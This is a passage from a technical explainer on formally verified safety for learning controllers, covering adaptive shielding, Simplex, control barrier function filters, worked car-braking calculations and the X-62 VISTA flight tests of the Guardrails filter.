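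*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, including Platzer, 2025) replaces the list of candidates with a range. In one example, a train's real acceleration is θ·u + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof holds for any values of θ and φ within stated bounds. The system starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as it measures how the train responds, so the learner gradually gains freedom.

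Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee is now probabilistic. The designers set a total probability of failure for the whole run, and each tightening of the bounds uses up part of it. The learner can choose which measurements to combine, but it must choose them without seeing their values. Otherwise it could select only the readings that justify looser restrictions, which would invalidate the statistics.

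### Learning from camera images

JSC assumes that the learner receives exact positions and speeds. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) weaken this assumption in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner receives images, and a separate neural network finds the objects that matter for safety. They trained this network on images made by pasting a single picture of each object onto a background in many positions. The controller monitor uses the detected positions, with a margin for error, and replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one.

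They compared this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks. PPO alone took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task during training, and the protected learner took none. The protected learner's final reward was about the same as PPO's on three tasks and much higher on the fourth, cruise control.

One task tested whether a learner would break the safety rule to earn more reward. The learner earned reward for cleaning up messes, and hitting an obstacle created new messes to clean. The monitor removed this option without changing the reward function.

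The proof assumes that the detector's error never exceeds the margin. Nothing guarantees this for a neural network, especially on images unlike those it was trained on. Unlike JSC, the system has no model monitor, so it never lifts its restrictions on the learner, but it also cannot detect when its model is wrong.

### Comparison with shields and Simplex

In their review, Fulton and Platzer object that Alshiekh and colleagues' shields cannot express continuous motion. The designers must trust that the finite model represents that motion correctly. A proof in differential dynamic logic uses the equations of motion directly and can leave quantities such as braking strength as symbols, so one proof covers many cars.

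Shields have the advantage of automation, whereas JSC needs a person to write ctrl and help prove it safe. The learner can choose only from the actions that this person thought to include, which is one reason the cruise control policy fell behind so often.

Fulton and Platzer also claim that JSC has an advantage over Simplex because it transfers both the controller and the proof about it to the learning system. This is a difference in practice rather than a limit of Simplex. Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA have since proved a general Simplex rule in the same logic, using the theorem prover PVS, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*.

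Their rule divides the safety proof into three parts. First, the system must start in a suitable state. Second, between two checks by the monitor, the untrusted controller must be unable to violate the safety requirement or bring the system to a state from which it can't recover. Third, the backup controller must keep the system safe from any state in which it may take over. The untrusted controller can be a black box, although the examples assume limits on its speed.

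Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to a drone following another, a drone dodging an oncoming aircraft, and a fixed-wing aircraft that must stay inside a circular area. While trying to prove the first example safe, they found that the interval between checks must not exceed the difference between the drone's highest and lowest speeds, divided by its braking rate.

A proof about a model also has to hold for the software that runs. For their 2019 experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors into Python by hand, which could introduce errors. The tool VeriPhy avoids this step by generating verified code from the model. When that code rejects an action, it uses a fallback controller's action instead, much as a Simplex switch does, whereas JSC lets the learner choose another permitted action.

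### Tests so far

The experiments on JSC, on candidate models and on camera images all ran in simulation. More recent work uses more realistic software, but not real vehicles.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied JSC to a neural network driving in a highway simulator. The simulator differed so much from its own written specification that the exact model monitor would have switched off JSC's protection in most states. For example, the "brake" action lowered a target speed, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. They trained a new network with direct control of acceleration, and relaxed the model monitor to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant.

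The relaxed test would keep the weak-braked car under restriction at (−5.35, 2.3), since h is still positive there. But it would not detect the weak brakes, so it would permit the fatal second of coasting. The exact test is too strict for real hardware, where measurement noise alone could make it fail, so a practical model must include an error tolerance.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, worked with Autoware, an open-source driving system that people also use on real roads. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified model of a car stays close to its planned path, then checked recordings of simulated drives through a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, against the proof's conditions.

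With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, 84% of the recorded stretches in a simple simulator met all the conditions and reached their target point. In a more detailed simulator, 77% did. No stretch that met the conditions missed its target. The controller was conventional rather than learned, and the monitor only analysed recordings and never intervened. Ishii notes that earlier applications of ModelPlex to autonomous vehicles had used only simple simulators.

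## Control barrier functions as safety filters

The monitors in JSC and Simplex accept or reject a command, whereas a filter built on a control barrier function corrects it, changing it as little as possible. If the learned controller commands full acceleration towards the wall, the car might accelerate gently or brake gently, depending on how close it is to the edge of its safe set.

### The condition that keeps h non-negative

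The method applies to machines whose equations of motion have the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)·u,

where x is the state, x' is its rate of change and u is the command. The term f(x) is the motion that happens whatever the command, and g(x)·u is the command's effect. The car fits this form, because its position changes at rate x2 regardless of the command and its speed changes at rate u.

A control barrier function h is a smooth function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. At every state in the set, at least one command within the machine's limits must satisfy

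h' ≥ −α·h,

where h' is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designers choose. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all.

The condition allows h to fall no faster than h' = −α·h. At that limit, h shrinks as h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Any other permitted motion keeps h on or above this curve, because the condition prevents h·e^(αt) from decreasing. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

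The term α·h makes the filter act before the system reaches the edge. In theory, applying the condition only at the edge would be enough, and there it requires only that h not decrease. Hobbs and colleagues consider this impractical for a filter because the edge has no thickness. Designers can replace α·h with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero, which changes how gradually the filter intervenes.

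### Finding the nearest acceptable command

For a system of this form, h' depends linearly on u. At each step, the filter therefore minimises the squared distance between u and the requested command, subject to h' ≥ −α·h and the limits on u. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With several commands, such as steering and acceleration, the program can adjust them together. The car has only one command, so the filter sends the smaller of the request and the largest acceptable value.

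As before, h = −2·x1 − x2² and h' = −2·x2·(1 + u) for the car. At (−8, 3), h is 7 and h' is −6·(1 + u), so the condition becomes

u ≤ 7α/6 − 1.

With α = 1, a request for full acceleration becomes about 0.17. With α = 0.5, it becomes about −0.42, so the car starts braking. With α = 2, the filter would pass the request unchanged and have to brake harder later.

The next table follows the car if the controller requests full acceleration throughout and a filter with α = 1 updates its command continuously.

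| Second | Position | Speed | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −5.07 | 2.75 | −0.53 |
| 2 | −2.63 | 2.08 | −0.77 |
| 3 | −0.96 | 1.25 | −0.86 |
| 4 | −0.14 | 0.39 | −0.84 |

The car then approaches the wall more and more slowly without touching it. Given the same requests, the Simplex switch sent −1, −1, 1, −1 and −1. Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods at ten decisions a second, with the car starting from rest at −1.75. The barrier filters intervened more gradually and were slightly more cautious, because of the α term.

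### What goes wrong between decisions

The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a computer sends a command and keeps it fixed until the next update. If the car's command is updated once a second and stays at 0.17 for the whole second, the car reaches (−4.92, 3.17), where h is about −0.19. Even with full braking from there, it would stop about 0.1 units beyond the wall.

The filter limited how fast h was falling at the start of the second. The car then gained speed, and h fell faster. Holding u for one second from (−8, 3) leaves

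h = 1 − 7u − u²,

which is non-negative only for commands up to about 0.14. That is the limit the JSC controller monitor found, because its formula covers the whole second.

Once the car is outside the safe set, no available command satisfies the filter's condition. Because h is negative, the condition requires h to rise, which would take a command below −1.03, but the brakes' limit is −1. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for cases in which the quadratic program has no solution.

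More frequent decisions make the problem much smaller. If the car holds 0.17 for a tenth of a second, h falls only from 7 to about 6.3. A smaller α also helps. With α = 0.5, holding −0.42 for a full second leaves h at about 3.7. Designers still have to check that the decision rate and α suit each other, because the continuous-time proof doesn't cover this.

### Why a valid h is hard to find

Designers need a model of the right form, a valid h, and a machine with enough control authority, meaning its brakes, motors or control surfaces can always satisfy the condition. The car has enough because full braking keeps h constant everywhere in the safe set.

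The distance to the wall, −x1, is a simpler function but does not work directly as h. Its rate of change, −x2, does not contain u, so the condition does not restrict which command the filter can send. Extensions called high-order control barrier functions deal with this by applying the condition twice. For the car, the first application gives a speed limit, x2 ≤ −α·x1, and the second limits how fast the car may approach that speed limit.

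With α = 1 both times, the speed limit equals the distance to the wall, so the rule allows a speed of 3 at position −3. To stay within the limit from there, the car would have to brake at a rate of 3, but its maximum is 1. At that rate it needs 4.5 units to stop and has only 3. The construction assumes unlimited braking, so it fails for this car.

This difficulty extends well beyond cars. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that there are systematic ways to construct safe sets when commands are unlimited, but that limits on commands make this quite difficult. The general method is to solve a partial differential equation over all possible states. The work grows so quickly with the number of variables that it becomes impractical for complex machines, much as it does with a shield's grid.

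A small safe set is usually easy to find. A robot that never moves hits nothing stationary, as Hsu and colleagues point out, but it may not satisfy its customers. They also recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe gap in highway traffic.

Allowing for errors in the model shrinks the set further. Suppose wind can add up to 0.1 to the car's acceleration. Full braking then guarantees a deceleration of only 0.9, so h becomes −1.8·x1 − x2², and the condition must hold for the strongest tailwind. At (−8, 3) with α = 1, the largest acceptable command drops from 0.17 to −0.1. This h is a robust control barrier function, and its guarantee holds for any wind within the stated limit.

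### Building the safe set from a backup manoeuvre

In the backup-set method, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state while the machine runs and checks that it ends safely, as some Simplex monitors do. This avoids having to find a formula for the barrier function.

The filter also records the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and uses it as h. From (−8, 3), full braking brings the car to rest at −3.5, so the margin is 3.5. In general the margin is −x1 − x2²/2, half of the earlier h, so the simulation recovers the car's largest safe set without anyone having to derive its formula.

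Simplex checks only whether the manoeuvre would succeed, whereas a barrier filter also uses the size of the margin to determine how much to correct the command.

Putting this margin into a quadratic program takes more computation, because the filter must calculate how a small change in the current state would alter the simulated path. For a model with n variables, this means tracking n² extra quantities along that path, or 64 for eight variables.

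Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation in a system called Guardrails, which blends the requested command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)·request + λ·backup, where λ = e^(−β·margin).

The designers choose β. With β = 0.5, λ is about 0.17 for the car at (−8, 3), so a request for full acceleration becomes about 0.65. As the margin shrinks to zero, λ rises to 1 and the backup takes over completely. This is enough for the safety proof because the backup manoeuvre keeps the machine in the set from any point on its edge.

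Blending is simpler than optimisation, but it does not find the safe command closest to the requested one. If the controller's command were to coast at (−8, 3), Guardrails would brake slightly, at about 0.17, while the quadratic program with α = 1 would leave the command unchanged.

### The X-62 VISTA flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight control software. They made five flights with the US Air Force Test Pilot School from Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. The aircraft can fly under AI control, but in these tests a human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points. To the team's knowledge, this was the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

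The model treated the aircraft as a point mass with eight state variables. It left out wind and any difference between where the aircraft points and where it is going. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn away from a geofence (the boundary of a forbidden area), in whichever direction was shorter.

In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within these limits, and the pilot kept partial control throughout. But while the pilot pushed against the limits, the aircraft bobbed near them as λ rose and fell. Stronger intervention would have reduced the bobbing, but the team decided against it to leave the pilot more control. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor.

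In another test the pilot flew straight at a geofence. Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the boundary, and Guardrails resisted. The most demanding test combined a geofence, an altitude floor and limits on load factor, the g-force on the aircraft and pilot. Over ten minutes the pilot tried several times to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed within the geofence and above the floor.

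The aircraft exceeded its load factor limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced the limit by restricting the commanded load factor, to between 0.2 and 4 g in the first test. In the model, the aircraft's load factor approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it. The real aircraft's response was more complicated and overshot. A safety margin on the command could have kept the load factor within the limit, but the overshoots show that a guarantee based on a simplified model can fail even in a successful test.

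These flights are strong evidence that a backup-set filter can run on a fast, complex aircraft. They provide less evidence about the quadratic program, which Guardrails does not use, or about learned controllers, which may fail in ways that a test pilot would not think to try. The pilot could also take over, and did so to end one test.

### Masking, replacing and projecting actions

When the controller is still learning, the type of intervention affects what it learns. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2023) divides the methods into three groups. Masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. The methods in the car example fit these groups as follows.

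| Method | Type of intervention | Command at (−8, 3) if the learner wants to accelerate fully |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | Masking | 0 or −1, chosen by the learner |
| JSC | Masking | anything from −1 to about 0.14, chosen by the learner |
| Post-shield | Replacement | 0 or −1, chosen by the shield |
| Simplex | Replacement | −1 |
| Barrier filter, α = 1 | Projection | about 0.17 |

Guardrails falls between replacement and projection, because it moves every command part of the way towards the backup.

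Krasowski and colleagues compared the three types on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone. Replacement performed best, although it is comparatively simple to build. Training also improved when the learner received a penalty each time the safety check intervened, which agrees with Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiment.

The advantage of replacement may not carry over to other tasks. Both tests reward a learner for holding a machine steady, which a typical backup controller already does. On a road, a backup controller that brakes to a standstill keeps the car safe but gets it no closer to its destination, so projection's smaller corrections could matter more. Krasowski and colleagues likewise say the choice depends on the safety rule, the learning algorithm and whether the actions are discrete or continuous.

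### Robots and road vehicles

A table in a 2022 survey by Hobbs and colleagues lists work applying barrier filters to walking robots, exoskeletons, robot arms, grasping, Segways, drones exploring unknown surroundings, and a motorised cycle for rehabilitation. It also includes the Robotarium, a laboratory whose swarm of small robots people can use remotely. A filter suits such a laboratory well because its staff cannot verify every program that visitors want to run.

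Before the VISTA flights, Singletary and others had tested the blended filter outdoors on a quadrotor. The filter brought the drone to a stop from more than 100 km/h without letting it cross a geofence. Other researchers have used barrier functions with much cruder models on real drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. Some of these models treat the robot as a point whose velocity the controller can set directly. Theoretical results show when safety in such a model carries over to the full robot, which makes the method practical for robots with many joints.

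In 2014, Aaron Ames (a member of the VISTA team) and two colleagues introduced the quadratic-program filter and applied it to adaptive cruise control, and driving has been a standard example since. The filter keeps a safe distance from the car in front while following the driver's chosen speed as closely as it can. Hobbs and colleagues also list two research projects on lane keeping, and Hegde and Bouroche's lane-changing shield relies on barrier functions. Adaptive cruise control is available in ordinary cars, but its popularity as a research example does not mean that those cars use this filter.

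Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops robot safety technology from this research on barrier filters, and so has a business interest in the flight tests succeeding.
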